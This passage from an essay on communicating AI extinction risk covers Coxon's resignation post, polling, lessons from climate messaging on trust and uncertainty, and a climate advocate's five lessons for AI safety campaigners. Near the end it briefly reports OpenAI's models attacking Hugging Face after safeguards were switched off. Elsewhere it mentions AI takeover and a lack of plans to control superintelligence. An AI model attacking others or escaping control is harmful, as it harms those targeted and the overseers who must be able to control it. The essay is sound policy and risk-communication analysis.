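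The largest real-world test of blunt speech came in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first two days.

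Some people who still worked at the company supported Coxon. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10 per cent, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with what he wrote, because saying that a company can't control its product is unlikely to attract investors.

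Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development and arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development.

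Lichtenberg thinks the post spread widely mainly because Americans had already turned against the industry. When Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT and data centres were not a political issue. Opposition to data centres became a majority view only in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71 per cent opposed having one nearby. None of these questions was about extinction, so the polls show that people were ready to listen to criticism of AI companies, not that Coxon had persuaded them. The YouGov poll had already found widespread fear of extinction a year earlier.

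Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. If a few large accounts happen to share a post early, it can spread widely while an almost identical one gets little attention. So Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

The episode shows that a warning of extinction can get politicians' attention, despite what Trippenbach's ranking might suggest. But Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, and respected colleagues confirmed what he said, whereas the survey messages were not attributed to anyone. The episode also illustrates the gap between sharing a warning and making an effort to act on it, since little more than 100 people attended when Coxon joined a rally outside Anthropic ten weeks later. A weekday protest in one city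 is a poor measure of concern, and other readers may have written to their representatives, but 100 million views clearly did not create a mass movement.

### How to keep people's trust

A message that motivates people now can damage trust for years if it turns out to be wrong. Ted Nordhaus, a long-standing critic of environmental alarm, argues in The New Atlantis' *Did Exxon Make It Rain Today?* that this has happened with climate change. He says advocates used to make catastrophic claims about 5°C of warming and, when projections fell, made the same claims about 3°C. In a Gallup poll he cites, 61 per cent of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming, compared with 63 per cent in 1989, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans had widened.

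Nordhaus reasonably criticizes claims that never change when the evidence does. But scientists can have good reasons to lower a danger threshold, as they did for coral reefs. Nordhaus also blames catastrophic messages for the political divide without separating their effect from the effects of party leaders or industry lobbying.

Experts can also lose trust by understating a danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because their profession values restraint. One of their examples was sea-level rise, which had outpaced earlier projections. Bendell similarly complains that some scientists avoid bleak conclusions because they expect the public to despair. If experts adjust their claims to produce a desired reaction, nobody can take those claims at face value, and the same is true of campaigners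 who exaggerate for a good cause.

Speakers who admit uncertainty seem to lose little trust if they are specific. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, and less than vaguer verbal warnings did. Readers can also misunderstand words given without numbers. David Budescu and colleagues showed in 2009 that many readers of IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean well below the official 90 per cent, and that printing the number next to the phrase helped.

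Numerical estimates of risk also need context. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Most people would take that as a measured failure rate, whereas Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that other experts dispute. Anyone giving such an estimate should say whose it is, what outcome and period it covers, and how far other estimates differ. Someone whose estimate is 10 per cent should also say that they expect humanity to survive.

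There is less evidence on how to correct mistakes. In a 2015 study by Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg, scientists were less harsh on a colleague whose finding had failed to replicate if the colleague admitted the error. Political opponents may be less forgiving, but they might also expose a mistake that a campaigner tries to hide. Publishing corrections also gives the audience a reason to believe the claims that remain.

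Climate campaigners could honestly warn that existing policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, with roughly a one-in-three chance of more, and that every tenth of a degree avoided reduces the damage. People warning about AI could say that informed estimates of the probability of extinction range from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent, that nobody can yet verify an advanced system's goals, and that governments can still limit what companies build. Both warnings include something people can do, and neither would lose credibility if no catastrophe had happened by 2030.

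### Five lessons from a climate campaigner

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by a climate advocate, offers AI safety advocates five lessons from the climate movement's mistakes. The lessons are one person's reading of history, and the evidence supports some better than others.

The author says the climate movement wrongly treated 1.5°C as the edge of a cliff, and the history of that target supports this. The warning against false cliffs also applies to arguments about the exact year when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive, since people define the term differently and a system could be dangerous without meeting any of the definitions. It applies less well to an AI takeover, which would be a real cliff if it happened, even though nobody knows where the edge is. The author suggests looking for preparations that would help under any forecast.

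For years, climate campaigners also treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation is still underfunded. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, argue that society should similarly prepare for advanced AI, because prevention gets harder as more developers become able to build it. This is good advice for cyberattacks, fraud and job losses, though people who mainly fear extinction have some reason to put prevention first.

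The author thinks the movement was mostly wrong to dismiss China. China contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, but it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. It is also still the largest emitter, and analysts rate its plans as highly insufficient. This shows that a rival can become useful, but it is weak evidence that China would agree to limit AI. A country can profit from selling solar panels whatever others do, but a country that stops developing AI gives up an advantage unless its rivals stop too. A treaty would therefore depend on inspections and on China's fear of losing control.

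The author says another mistake was to rely on facts and fear. In an Anthropic survey the author cites, 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses and only 27 per cent about rogue AI, the lowest-ranked concern. This agrees with Trippenbach's results, so starting with everyday concerns is sensible advice for most audiences. But the author's claim that constant doomsday messages produced denial and helplessness goes beyond the evidence. Fear had positive effects on average in the health studies, and in the climate experiment it reduced policy support only among people who were already less convinced. Facts had some effect too, since telling liberals about the scientific consensus increased their tree planting.

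Finally, the author warns against waiting for a crisis to force governments to act. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not transform climate policy. The author draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident fits this well. The country already had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement and a plan to phase out nuclear power, and it shut eight reactors within months. These examples are selected, though, and it is easy to explain afterwards why a crisis did or didn't matter.

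This lesson probably carries over best. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, commentators pointed out that the company had switched off the safeguards, and the media turned to other stories. AI safety has plenty of policy proposals but few organised supporters, so another shock could pass in the same way. Its advocates also have a harder case to make than climate campaigners did, because some people expect AI to bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a crisis that convinced everyone could come too late for anyone to respond.
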